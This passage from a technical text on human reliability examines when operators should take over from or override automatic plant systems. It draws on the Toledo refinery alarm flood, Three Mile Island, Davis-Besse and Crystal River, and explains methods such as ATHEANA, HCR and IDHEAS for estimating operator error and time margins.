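The alarm flood's effect on each decision is harder to judge. It probably did not cause the operators to open the naphtha valve. They had no clear instructions for a full naphtha drum, and one of them thought they could store the liquid in the idle gas plant. They also did not know that the day shift had closed the tower's liquid outlet. The flood better explains why the valve stayed open for 83 minutes, since the operators had the information they needed to find the source but had to pick it out from hundreds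 of other alarms.

Quieter alarms would also have been a weaker safeguard than an automatic shutoff. In 2019, operators at the same refinery had opened the same valve during an upset, and naphtha had overflowed along the same path without a fire. The refinery's follow-up dealt with a plugged pipe elsewhere in the gas plant. The refinery had identified a control that would close the naphtha valve automatically when the level was too high, but had not installed it. That control would have stopped the flow without anyone having to diagnose the overflow.

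The refinery's monthly alarm figures gave little warning. The standard most companies use, ISA 18.2, recommends that an alarm system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That allows roughly seven hours a month, which could all fall on one shift. The console met the standard's targets in most months of 2022. After the accident, the CSB recommended judging each flood by its length and peak rate. The CSB later reported that the refinery's new operator had begun measuring floods daily and reviewing every case in which a console exceeded a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

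### Fewer alarms or fewer tasks

Companies can reduce the load on an operator during an upset by cutting the number of alarms or automating more of the response. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) reports an experiment in which the Center for Operator Performance, a US research group, compared the two approaches.

Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant worked on a realistic simulator of their own process. In every run, a refrigeration compressor tripped and the operator had to isolate the plant. One valve that the operator closed stayed open, although the display showed it as closed, and the operator had to discover this. Each operator completed four runs, with a different faulty valve each time:

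- The alarm system produced either about 250 alarms or, with logic that suppressed alarms irrelevant to a tripped plant, about five.
- The operator made either about 120 control moves by hand or, with a program that brought the plant to a safe holding state, about eight.

The program for the holding state lowered operators' workload ratings and reduced the amount of gas the plant burned off in its flare. Cutting the alarms also lowered the workload ratings but left flaring about the same. The researchers totalled the flaring from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so a slower diagnosis normally meant more flaring. One reading is that having fewer moves to make helped operators find the valve sooner, while silencing alarms made them more comfortable but no faster. But the program may also have reduced flaring directly by isolating the plant more quickly.

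The experiment's conditions favoured both techniques. The operators knew that the compressor would trip and that a valve would fail, so the experiment did not test how they respond to surprise. The trip was a familiar event with a written procedure, and designers can work out in advance which alarms it makes irrelevant. At Toledo, several upsets overlapped in a combination that the night shift's coordinator had never seen. Suppression logic for a single compressor trip would have helped little there, but simpler measures might have helped. Six alarms accounted for almost half of the 765 that sounded in the last 75 minutes, and a short delay before an alarm could repeat would have removed many of them.

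Ranking alarms by importance can also help. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which 92 people, mostly engineering students, took over a simulated formaldehyde plant after a controller or valve failed. A group whose alarms were not ranked chose between them by trial and error and responded more slowly than groups with ranked alarms. Some of its members first followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm was critical.

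In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none did. Although experienced operators might be more disciplined, the result suggests that removing alarms works better than telling people to ignore them.

### What happens to manual skill

Bainbridge expected hand control to deteriorate without practice. Studies of airline pilots partly support this and suggest some skills last much longer than others.

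In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised these skills. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

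A larger study found that control skill can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a precise landing approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with less recent practice flew less accurately, especially those on long-haul fleets, who make few landings. The two results are compatible because a pilot can fly safely but less precisely than a colleague who practises more.

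In a takeover, losing thinking skills may be more dangerous than losing hand-control skills, because it directly affects diagnosis and may not show up in a test of how smoothly someone handles the controls. However, neither study measured pilots taking over in an emergency.

The BEA found that the copilots of Air France 447 had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where aircraft normally cruise on autopilot. This is a different problem from fading skill, because they had never had a chance to acquire the skill. More hand-flown landings would not necessarily have helped, since an aircraft near its maximum altitude has much less margin before a stall and requires smaller stick movements.

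Process operators have described a similar gap. Bullemer and Reising, in *Managing Human Reliability*, look back at a study of five industrial plants in 1993 and 1994. Several operators said it was hard to stay familiar with controlling the process when advanced automatic control was in use. They had help displays but needed experience of intervening by hand. Staff at the plants gave four reasons why manual interventions had made upsets worse: operators misjudged the situation, responded too slowly, chose the wrong action or entered the wrong command.

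Bullemer and Reising considered the behaviour of the process the greatest obstacle. Some disturbances required an extremely quick response, while others required the operator to make a change and then wait for it to work through the plant. The Toledo operators had to wait when they changed the crude feed, and saw the main effect 40 minutes later. Some processes are harder still, because the plant's first response to a correct action makes it look like a mistake.

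### A level that first moves the wrong way

In most pressurized-water reactors, hot water from the reactor flows through tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water around them. Operators or an automatic controller must keep that surrounding water at the right level, because a low level can uncover the tubes so that they remove less heat, and a high level can let water into the steam pipes and damage the turbine.

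The water level in a steam generator is difficult to control by hand because the boiling water is full of steam bubbles, which take up space. When an operator adds cooler feedwater, some of the bubbles collapse, and the measured level falls even though the generator contains more water. Operators call this shrink. The opposite effect, swell, occurs when the turbine draws more steam. The pressure drops, more bubbles form, and the level rises even though the generator is losing water.

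A simple model shows why this misleads people. Suppose the steam flow stays constant and the operator increases the feedwater flow by a fixed amount. The change in the measured level after $t$ seconds is approximately

$$\Delta L(t) = rt - S\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

- $r$ is the rate at which the extra water eventually raises the level.
- $S$ is the total drop caused by collapsing bubbles.
- $\tau$ is the time constant of the collapse, after which about 63% of the drop has occurred.

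The level moves the wrong way at first whenever $S$ is larger than $r\tau$. For example, if $r$ is 0.1% of the gauge's range per second, $S$ is 3% and $\tau$ is 10 seconds, the level falls for 11 seconds and takes about 28 seconds to return to where it started. An operator who does not expect this may conclude after 10 seconds that the first increase was too small, and add the same amount again.

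| Time after the first increase | Change in level, one increase | Change in level, second increase at 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| 20 seconds | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| 30 seconds | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| 60 seconds | +3.0% | +5.0% |

At 20 seconds, the second increase appears to have made things worse, which may prompt the operator to make a third. By 60 seconds the level is rising at 12% a minute, twice as fast as after a single increase, and it will keep rising until the operator cuts the feedwater back to match the steam flow. The cut is also misleading at first, because fewer bubbles collapse and the level briefly rises further. An operator who reacts to each movement can drive the level up and down until it reaches a limit that trips the reactor.

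This is partly a limit of the process, which practice cannot remove. In the model, neither a person nor a machine can hold the level tightly on a timescale shorter than about $S/r - \tau$, which is 20 seconds with these numbers. A skilled operator makes a small change, waits for the false response to pass, and starts to cut the flow back before the level reaches its target.

At higher power, automatic controllers avoid much of the problem by measuring the steam and feedwater flows as well as the level. They match the two flows and use the level for slower corrections. An operator who takes over can do the same if the flow readings are reliable. At low power, the flow measurements are less accurate, and the colder feedwater causes a larger shrink. Plants often left this stage to manual control, and for many years feedwater problems were a leading cause of reactor trips.

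The operator may have had little chance to learn the response by watching, because a good automatic controller makes small, well-timed changes that keep the level almost constant. The large false movements appear mainly when someone controls the level badly.

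## Taking over when the automatic system was right

In most of the earlier cases, the automation had failed, reached its limits or lost its readings. Sometimes, though, the automation is working correctly and a person stops it, blocks it or tries to act before it does. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a misleading level reading led the crew to throttle an automatic system that was protecting the reactor. That reading misled them for about three hours, whereas the level in a steam generator can mislead an operator for half a minute.

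### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was at 97% power. Workers had spent about 11 hours trying to clear a blocked pipe with compressed air, and moisture got into the air lines that controlled some feedwater valves. Those valves closed, the steam generators lost their feedwater and the reactor tripped. The emergency feedwater system started, but valves in its pipes were shut, probably since maintenance two days earlier. The reactor coolant heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open.

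The relief valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the coolant's pressure. In most leaks, the pressurizer's water level falls as the reactor loses water. Because this leak was at the top of the tank, water flowed up towards the opening, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed more water in, so the level rose while the reactor was emptying.

The falling pressure had automatically started the emergency injection pumps. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer and concluded that the system had too much water. They feared "going solid", where the pressurizer fills completely and loses the steam cushion that keeps the pressure steady. They had come from the US Navy's nuclear programme, which treated this as a major danger, and the plant's procedures limited the level to 400 inches. With the level at 363 inches and rising, they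 cut injection to almost nothing.

The times below come from the NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*.

| Time (a.m.) | Plant | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00:49 | Relief valve sticks open | Sees a light that indicates it is closed |
| 4:05 | Pressurizer level is high and rising | Throttles injection |
| 4:08 | Steam generators have no feedwater | Finds the shut emergency feedwater valves and opens them |
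| 4:14 to 4:20 | Tank that collects the relief valve's discharge bursts its safety disk | Notes the pressure drop but does not suspect a leak |
| From 4:25 | Relief valve's discharge pipe is hot | Twice attributes this to the valve's first opening |
| 4:38 | Pumps are removing water from the bottom of the containment building | Turns the pumps off |
| 5:14 and 5:41 | Reactor coolant pumps vibrate as they take in steam with the water | Shuts them down |
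| 6:22 | Leak stops | Closes a second valve in the relief valve's pipe |
| 7:20 | Injection resumes | Restarts it by hand |

The restart came at 7:20 according to the NRC's log, but at 8:17 according to its summary of the accident. By then the water had fallen to about three feet above the bottom of the fuel, and parts of the fuel had passed 2,500°F (about 1,370°C). The NRC judged that throttling the injection substantially caused the core damage.

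Each warning had an innocent explanation. The light showed the electrical command to the relief valve instead of the valve's position, just as a "manual" lamp wired to a button shows only that someone pressed it. The valve had leaked before the accident, so the crew was used to a hot discharge pipe. Other useful indicators were on panels that the operators could not see from their usual positions. The crew closed off the leak but left injection throttled for another hour because they thought the reactor was full. The NRC credited outsiders with eventually identifying the right response.

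Hanauer (1982) writes in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that one of the errors in the accident was the belief that a full pressurizer meant a full reactor. He also endorses an NRC inquiry's conclusion that the main causes, including poor training, procedures and instruments, were outside the operators' control.

### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an operator understood what the reactor needed but pressed the wrong buttons. Shortly after 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, a main feedwater pump tripped, which *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* attributes to a capacitor failure. The reactor tripped 30 seconds later. A false signal then closed the valves that supplied steam to the other main pump, which slowed over the next few minutes.

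The Davis-Besse plant had an automatic system that started auxiliary feedwater when the water level in the steam generators fell too low. According to the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the plant trained operators to trip by hand any system they expected to trip automatically. One operator got permission to trip this system by hand, hoping to save some of the water in the steam generators.

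The controls were two columns of five buttons, one column for each channel of the system. The operator needed the fourth button in each column, for low water level, but pressed the top one in each, for low steam pressure. Low pressure suggests a broken steam pipe, so the system cuts off water to the affected steam generator and feeds the other. Because he had signalled a break in both, the system cut off water to both generators.

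| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:41:04 | Channel 1 detects low level and starts auxiliary feedwater automatically |
| 1:41:08 | Operator presses the two low-pressure buttons |
| 1:41:13 | Channel 2 detects low level, but the low-pressure command has priority |
| 1:41:31 and 1:41:44 | Both auxiliary pumps trip because they are running too fast |
| 1:42:00 | Shift supervisor cancels the wrong command, but the isolation valves stay shut |
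| 1:44 | Operators leave the control room to restore equipment by hand |
| 1:47:48 and 1:49:28 | They open the two isolation valves |
| 1:51:30 | A small electric pump starts feeding one steam generator |
| 1:53:22 and 1:54:46 | Auxiliary pumps deliver significant flow |
| 2:04 | Plant is essentially stable |

The operator acted four seconds after the automatic system on one channel and five seconds before it on the other, so he would have gained almost nothing even if he had pressed the right buttons.

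The panel made the error easy to make. It was behind the main console at knee height, and no button was labelled for starting auxiliary feedwater. The operator had never used these buttons, and his training simulator did not include them. The plant's owner, Toledo Edison, had told the NRC in January 1985 that the buttons needed redesigning, but did not plan to finish the work until late 1986.

The supervisor corrected the command within a minute, and the NRC concluded that the error would have had no significant effect if the equipment had worked. But the wrong command had closed two normally open valves, and badly set switches probably prevented them from reopening. The pump trips were a separate failure.

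To recover, staff had to run through the plant, unlock doors and valves, and work equipment by hand. An assistant supervisor prepared the electric pump in about four minutes, a job that had taken others 15 to 20 minutes in walk-throughs. Two operators could not get the auxiliary pumps working until a more experienced colleague arrived and used a valve wrench. Both steam generators had essentially boiled dry, and the average coolant temperature peaked at 592°F, about 42°F above normal for a reactor that has just tripped. The plant suffered no major damage.

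The shift supervisor could also have had operators cool the reactor directly by pumping in water and letting coolant escape through the relief valve. He did not use this drastic option, which would have required days of cleaning up radioactive water. The procedure required it once both steam generators were dry, which they were by 1:48:51. The crew did not realize the generators were dry, because the level gauge was too coarse and a display that would have shown the trend was out of order. The supervisor was also reluctant to contaminate the containment building and expected feedwater to return soon. It did, but the NRC warned that other crews might delay in the same way.

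During the recovery, Davis-Besse's relief valve stuck open as well. Its lights again showed the command sent to the valve instead of its actual position. A monitor fitted after Three Mile Island could have shown the flow, but it was about seven feet away and the operator did not look at it. He started to close the second valve 24 seconds later as a precaution, not knowing the relief valve had failed. The crew at Three Mile Island had taken 2 hours and 21 minutes to close theirs. The NRC thought that, of the improvements made since Three Mile Island, training in how plants behave during upsets had helped the Davis-Besse crew most.

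### Why one error lasted a minute and the other three hours

The Davis-Besse operator made a slip. He expected auxiliary feedwater, saw the pumps trip instead, and went back to the panel to find out why. At Three Mile Island, the operators did what they intended to do. To correct their error, they had to abandon their explanation of what was happening, but they could make each new symptom fit it.

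In December 1991, a crew at Crystal River Unit 3 in Florida made a similar mistake. A valve that sprays water into the pressurizer stuck partly open while its indicator showed it closed, and the reactor's pressure fell. The operators did not know why, but they expected to stop the fall themselves, so they bypassed the automatic safety systems for six minutes, against procedure. Supervisors told them to remove the bypass, and water injection started automatically. The crew stopped it for fear of overfilling the pressurizer but later restarted it. The pressure recovered after a supervisor suggested closing another valve in the spray line.

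At both Three Mile Island and Crystal River, people who had not made the original diagnosis helped correct it. This is a reason to bring someone new into the control room during an upset, though two cases are too few to tell how often it works.

### Why risk studies miss wrong actions

A probabilistic risk study of a plant starts with an event such as a leak. Analysts list the functions that would prevent damage, such as injecting water, and estimate the probability that each one fails. They usually consider operators at the points where a procedure requires them to act, and ask what happens if they don't. This produces a manageable list of omissions.

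No procedure lists all the wrong actions an operator could take. On the Davis-Besse panel, an operator who presses one button in each column has 25 possible pairs, and 24 of them are wrong. A control room with 1,000 controls has almost 500,000 pairs, even before the analyst considers timing. Most would be harmless or very unlikely, but the analyst has to find the few that are both harmful and plausible.

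Whether an action is wrong also depends on the plant's state. Throttling injection is correct when the reactor has plenty of water but dangerous when it is leaking, so an analyst cannot give the action one fixed probability of being an error.

Past data can understate the risk. The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) warns against leaving out accidents such as Three Mile Island on the grounds that the industry has fixed their causes. Without these accidents, the data contain no severely misleading situations, although new ones could still arise.

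### How ATHEANA searches for them

The NRC developed A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA) partly to find errors of commission. Analysts start with a function the plant needs rather than a list of every possible action. They ask how operators could defeat that function and look for situations in which doing so would seem right. An "error-forcing context" is a combination of plant conditions and performance influencing factors that makes an unsafe action more likely.

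The NRC's analysis of Three Mile Island works backwards from the accident. An analyst using ATHEANA's ten steps beforehand might have proceeded like this:

1. **Define the question.** Could operators stop emergency injection while the reactor still needs it?
2. **Set the scope.** Study small leaks, including those that follow a loss of feedwater.
3. **Describe the expected case.** Pressure and pressurizer level both fall, injection starts, and the level recovers.
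4. **Define the unsafe action.** Operators throttle or stop injection too early.
5. **Look for weaknesses in what operators know.** They have learned to fear a full pressurizer, and the procedure limits its level.
6. **Search for deviations from the expected case.** If the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, the level rises.
7. **Add complicating factors.** The valve's light shows only the command, and its discharge pipe is already hot.
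8. **Consider recovery.** Later symptoms include a burst disk and vibrating pumps, but a crew that believes the reactor is full may explain them away.
9. **Estimate the probability.**
10. **Add the result to the risk study.**

Step 6 is much easier in hindsight. According to the NRC, the industry had not recognized how important small leaks were, or how their symptoms could differ from those of the large leaks that plants were designed to withstand. An analyst in 1978 would have had to think of asking how a leak at the top of the pressurizer affects the water level inside it, and then calculate the answer.

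### What the probability depends on

ATHEANA splits the estimate in step 9 into three parts. Adding up the different contexts gives

$$P = \sum_i P(C_i)\,P(A \mid C_i)\,P(N \mid A, C_i)$$

- $P(C_i)$ is the probability of context $i$, given the initial event.
- $P(A \mid C_i)$ is the probability that operators take the unsafe action in that context.
- $P(N \mid A, C_i)$ is the probability that they then fail to correct it in time.

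Suppose one leak in 100 produces misleading readings, operators stop injection in half of those leaks, and half of the crews that stop it fail to restart it in time. These leaks contribute 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 to the probability that operators wrongly stop injection and don't restart it in time. In the other 99 leaks, suppose operators stop injection once in 1,000 times and fail to correct the error in a tenth of those cases. This adds only about 0.0001, so leaks with misleading readings account for 96% of the total.

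The last term matters because a context that causes an error can also prevent its correction. If the analyst assumed that crews in the misleading context also had a one-in-ten chance of failing to recover, that context's contribution would fall to 0.0005, a fifth of the original estimate.

The probability estimates rely heavily on judgement. To estimate the probability of a context, the NRC preferred plant statistics, then engineering calculations, then expert opinion. Its 2000 guidance recommended an initial probability of 0.5 for the unsafe action if the context made that action "virtually certain", because the NRC did not require much precision at that stage. Analysts could use simulator sessions to see whether a situation misled crews, but the NRC advised against calculating failure rates directly from those sessions.

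In 1999, an NRC advisory committee found that ATHEANA's qualitative part was well advanced but its quantitative part needed significant development. It also considered the term "error-forcing context" misleading in some situations. The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide*, published in 2007, set out a revised estimation procedure. Experts meet, discuss the evidence and each give a probability with an uncertainty range. They then agree on a shared estimate, and the analysts check that the results are plausible. This procedure makes the reasons for an estimate easier to examine, but agreement among experts does not show that the estimate is right.

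Dougherty, in *Human errors of commission revisited*, describes critics of assigning numbers to human error, who think that people cannot be quantified in this way and that plants need qualitative analysis. For Three Mile Island, qualitative analysis would have been enough to justify better valve indication and a clearer rule for when to stop injection. But a plant with many such findings and a limited budget needs some way to rank them, and even a rough probability can help.

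### Who should have the last word

Designers can also prevent harmful overrides by making them temporarily impossible. In reactors, machines already handle the immediate safeguards and people handle the follow-up, and Hanauer thought it worth investigating whether this was the best division. The dispute is over whether operators should be able to stop an automatic protective action once it has begun.

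The case for a temporary lock-out is that operators know least in the first few minutes of an event. The crew at Three Mile Island throttled injection less than five minutes after the reactor tripped. Regulators reason similarly when they set the minimum time that must pass before a safety analysis can assume manual action. A lock-out would also have stopped the crew at Crystal River from bypassing the safety systems.

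A lock-out that stops operators from throttling injection for a fixed time might only postpone the error. At Three Mile Island, a 30-minute lock-out would have ended at about 4:30 a.m., when the relief valve was still open and the crew still misunderstood the water level. A better rule would let operators throttle injection only when the coolant is well below its boiling point. This rule addresses the misunderstanding directly, but it relies on accurate temperature and pressure readings.

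Davis-Besse supports the case for letting operators override. The supervisor cancelled the wrong command after 52 seconds, which even a ten-minute lock would have prevented. The automatic system had also contributed to the emergency by closing the steam valves on a false signal. When the auxiliary pumps finally worked, they cooled the reactor too much. The average coolant temperature fell from 592°F to 540°F in about six minutes, and operators had to reduce the flow. The NRC also found that locked doors and valves could have seriously hampered the recovery.

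Other industries offer evidence for both sides. Lieberman had to override a refinery controller that was working from a false pressure reading, and the pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft needed to stop a system that was responding to a false sensor reading. But Air France 447 lost its stall protection when its speed readings became unreliable, so the pilots could stall the aircraft when they had the least information.

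A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. A lock-out reduces the expected harm if

$$(1-q)\,a\,H_n > q\,b\,H_f$$

- $q$ is the probability that an automatic action is a false alarm.
- $a$ is the probability that operators would stop an action that is needed.
- $b$ is the probability that they would stop a false one.
- $H_n$ is the harm from stopping a needed action.
- $H_f$ is the harm from letting a false one continue.

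Suppose nine out of ten injections are false alarms, and operators would stop 90% of the false ones and 1% of the needed ones. Suppose also that stopping a needed injection does 1,000 times as much harm as letting a false one continue. If the harm from one false injection counts as 1, letting operators intervene adds an average of 1.0 per injection by stopping needed ones and avoids 0.81 by stopping false ones, so allowing intervention and locking operators out are nearly equal. If misleading readings raise the probability of stopping a needed injection from 1% to 10%, the added harm rises to 10 and the lock-out is clearly better. The decision therefore depends on how often crews meet misleading situations, which is one of the hardest numbers to estimate in ATHEANA.

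How hard it should be for operators to override an automatic action can differ between systems in the same plant. Unnecessary coolant injection usually does far less harm than a damaged core, so there is a good case for making injection hard to stop. Isolating a steam generator removes a means of cooling, so operators need a quick way to reverse the command. At Davis-Besse, a false command to isolate both steam generators was dangerous within minutes.

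Designers must also decide whether operators should act before the automatic system does. The NRC called doing so "normally conservative and proper", and it can help if the automatic system is about to fail. But when the system works, acting early saves little time and gives the operator a chance to press the wrong button. At Davis-Besse, waiting five more seconds and then checking that both channels had started would have been safer.

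## Whether there is enough time

The Davis-Besse crew knew the steam generators needed feedwater, but both boiled dry before the crew could supply it. A correct takeover still fails if it comes too late. Analysts estimate this risk by comparing the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble until action no longer helps. The time required is how long the crew needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act.

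### Comparing two uncertain times

Neither time is a fixed number. Crews differ in speed, and the same fault can develop quickly or slowly depending on the state of the plant. If $T_r$ is the time required and $T_a$ the time available, the probability of running out of time is

$$P_t = P(T_r > T_a) = \int_0^\infty f_a(t)\,[1 - F_r(t)]\,dt$$

- $f_a(t)$ is the probability density of the time available.
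- $F_r(t)$ is the probability that the crew has finished by time $t$, so $1 - F_r(t)$ is the probability that it is still working.

The formula multiplies the likelihood of each possible deadline by the chance that the crew misses it, then adds up the results. It assumes that the time available and the time the crew needs are independent.

Suppose the storage tank's automatic level control fails with the supply valve too far closed. The level falls by 2.5% of the gauge's range a minute, and the pumps that draw on the tank run dry after a fall of 30%, so the operators have 12 minutes. The time crews take to restore the level by hand follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow crews. Its median is 6 minutes and its spread, $\sigma_r$, is 0.4, so about two-thirds of crews take between 4 and 9 minutes.

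If the time available is also lognormal, the integral simplifies to

$$P_t = \Phi\left(-\frac{\ln(m_a/m_r)}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_a^2}}\right)$$

Here $m_a$ and $m_r$ are the two medians, $\sigma_a$ is the spread of the time available, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With exactly 12 minutes available, $\sigma_a$ is zero and the failure probability is $\Phi(-0.693/0.4)$, or about 0.04. If demand for water varies, the time available might still have a median of 12 minutes but a spread of 0.3. The failure probability then doubles to about 0.08. It rises because most crews would finish within 12 minutes anyway, so losing a few minutes causes more failures than gaining a few prevents.

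An analyst who used single numbers could miss this, because the 95th percentile of the time required is 11.6 minutes, which is less than 12, so the takeover appears to pass a fairly strict test. The shape of the distribution also matters. For the fixed deadline, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal one would give 0.02 instead of 0.04, because it has fewer very slow crews.

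The two times may also depend on each other. A fast leak leaves less time, but it may produce clearer symptoms that the crew recognizes sooner. If the logarithms of the two times have a correlation of +0.5, the probability that the crew runs out of time falls from 0.08 to about 0.03. A fast leak may instead set off a flood of alarms that slows the crew down. The correlation is then negative, and at −0.5 the probability rises to about 0.13.

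The NRC's current method for human reliability analysis, IDHEAS-ECA, includes this calculation. Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022), in *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, applied it to workers who see a leak of a hazardous material such as uranium hexafluoride and have 60 seconds to reach safety. They estimated the time required in a confined space, a large space and outdoors, and compared each distribution with the 60-second limit. The method then combines $P_t$ with $P_c$, the probability of an error despite having enough time:

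$$\text{HEP} = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

If $P_c$ is 0.01 in the tank example, the overall human error probability (HEP) is about 0.09. Time pressure accounts for most of it, so a better-written procedure would help mainly if it made the crew faster.

### Curves from simulator times

Analysts in the 1980s tried to read these probabilities from time-reliability curves, which plot the probability that a crew has not yet responded against the time since the first cue. The best known is the Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) correlation, which Hannaman and colleagues developed in 1984 for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization. They based its curves on times from nuclear plant simulators. To make the results transferable, they divided each time by the median for the task:

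$$P(t) = \exp\left\{-\left[\frac{t/T_{1/2} - B}{A}\right]^C\right\}$$

$T_{1/2}$ is the median response time, which the analyst adjusts for the crew's experience and stress and for the quality of the displays. The constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on whether the behaviour is skill-based (practised and almost automatic), rule-based (following a procedure) or knowledge-based (working out what to do).

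Hannaman's own example is a crew that must shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic trip fails. The median response time was 25 seconds (10 to detect the failure and 15 to act), and an allowance for stress raised it to 32. The crew had 79 seconds to respond. The table gives the probability of no response in time for this case and for the tank with its fixed 12-minute deadline.

| Behaviour | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Manual shutdown | Tank |
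|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Hannaman classed the shutdown as skill-based. An analyst who thought the crew would have to work out what was happening would get a probability about 40 times higher from the same times. The result also depends on the median response time. If it were 40 seconds instead of 32, the skill-based probability would rise from 0.003 to 0.02. Nobody documented why the original estimate of the median was 25 seconds.

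Simulator tests gave the correlation limited support. EPRI ran operator reliability experiments to check it, and Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988) reported in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program* that the correlation's basic hypotheses were "partially valid" and needed more work. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared the curves with times from another full-scale simulator. The times agreed with the basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to the analyst's choice of behaviour type. It also questioned the proposed ways of estimating the median.

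Critics also objected that the curves treat a crew that never noticed the alarm the same way as one that noticed it but responded slowly. These failures have different causes, so one curve is unlikely to fit both. Another objection was that the curves leave out wrong diagnoses. The crew at Three Mile Island acted on a wrong diagnosis in less than five minutes, which would count as a success on a curve that records only whether people acted.

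The low probabilities that interest risk analysts also lie beyond most of the data. If the true failure probability is 0.003, an experimenter would need more than 300 simulator runs to expect one failure. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a probability as high as 0.14. Beyond the data, the curve comes from the equation the analyst has chosen to fit.

EPRI's later version, HCR/ORE, dropped the three types of behaviour and uses a lognormal curve like the one in the tank example. The curve's spread depends on how the plant prompts the response, such as whether the crew acts on an alarm or waits for a reading to reach a set value. Engineers still use HCR/ORE. At the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) tested how replacing an older method with HCR/ORE for the thinking part of selected operator actions changed the plant's calculated risk of core damage.

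### Estimating both distributions

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, working with the NRC, have tried to improve the basis for the estimates in IDHEAS-ECA (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024, *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*). Analysts usually take times from walk-throughs, training records or interviews and reduce them to a single figure, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. The researchers warned that this can hide the risk from variation between crews and plant conditions.

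Their method builds the distribution of the time required in two stages. The first stage covers the ordinary variation between crews facing the same situation, which the team estimated from a large set of times that crews took to complete control room tasks in simulated accidents. In the second stage, the analyst adjusts this distribution for the performance influencing factors in the case at hand, using research on how much each factor slows people down.

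In the tank example, the first stage might give the median of 6 minutes and the spread of 0.4. If research suggested that a poor display slows crews by 30%, the second stage would raise the median to 7.8 minutes. With 12 minutes available, the failure probability would rise from 0.04 to 0.14. A modest slowdown can therefore raise the failure probability substantially when crews have little time to spare.

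The team also developed guidance on the time available, for which simulator sessions are less helpful. They drew partly on a workshop that Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) describe in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*. Four NRC specialists in human reliability and two industry risk analysts met online for two and a half hours, and two more industry experts contributed by email. The organizers asked them about good practices and pitfalls in estimating the two times, but did not ask for numbers. That is reasonable for guidance, but an analyst still has to find the numbers for each plant.

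### Minimum times in nuclear plants

Regulators often avoid the probability calculation by requiring designers to allow a generous fixed period before relying on operators. Under the 30-minute rule, a common version long used in Germany, automatic systems must be able to handle a design-basis accident without operator action for the first half hour. In the United States, an American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard set minimum intervals that a plant's design had to provide before its safety analysis could assume that operators would act. The intervals were planning allowances with a safety margin, and the ANS did not intend them as targets for procedures or training.

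A fixed period is easy to check and leaves little room for optimistic estimates. But it allows much the same time for operating a single switch in the control room as for a job that sends people across the plant. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time each action needs. NRC staff had already warned that the intervals in the earlier edition came from tests with analogue controls and might not be accurate for digital ones.

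For actions that a safety analysis relies on, the NRC (2016) expects the plant's owner to show that the time available exceeds the time required, and that operators can act correctly and reliably within it. The review has four stages:

1. **Analysis.** Engineers calculate the time available from the plant's behaviour. They break the operators' work into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and estimate a time for each. They may assume only the minimum crew and only the displays and controls that would still be working.
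2. **Preliminary validation.** A separate group checks the estimates, for example with a walk-through or a mock-up. If the margin is less than 30 minutes, it should use at least two methods.
3. **Simulator test.** The plant's crews perform the action in real time. Their average must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.
4. **Monitoring.** The owner keeps checking that changes to equipment, procedures or training have not made the action slower.

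The owner must also justify the size of the margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. At Davis-Besse, correcting a mistake made in a moment required minutes of work on valves around the plant.

The margin makes the simulator test much harder to pass by luck. Suppose five crews try the tank takeover, with 12 minutes available. If they only had to finish in time, all five would pass about 81% of the time, even though the takeover fails one time in 25. If the longest recovery from an error takes 4 minutes, the margin requires every crew to finish within 8 minutes, and all five would do so only 26% of the time. When a manual action cannot pass, the NRC advises considering automating it.

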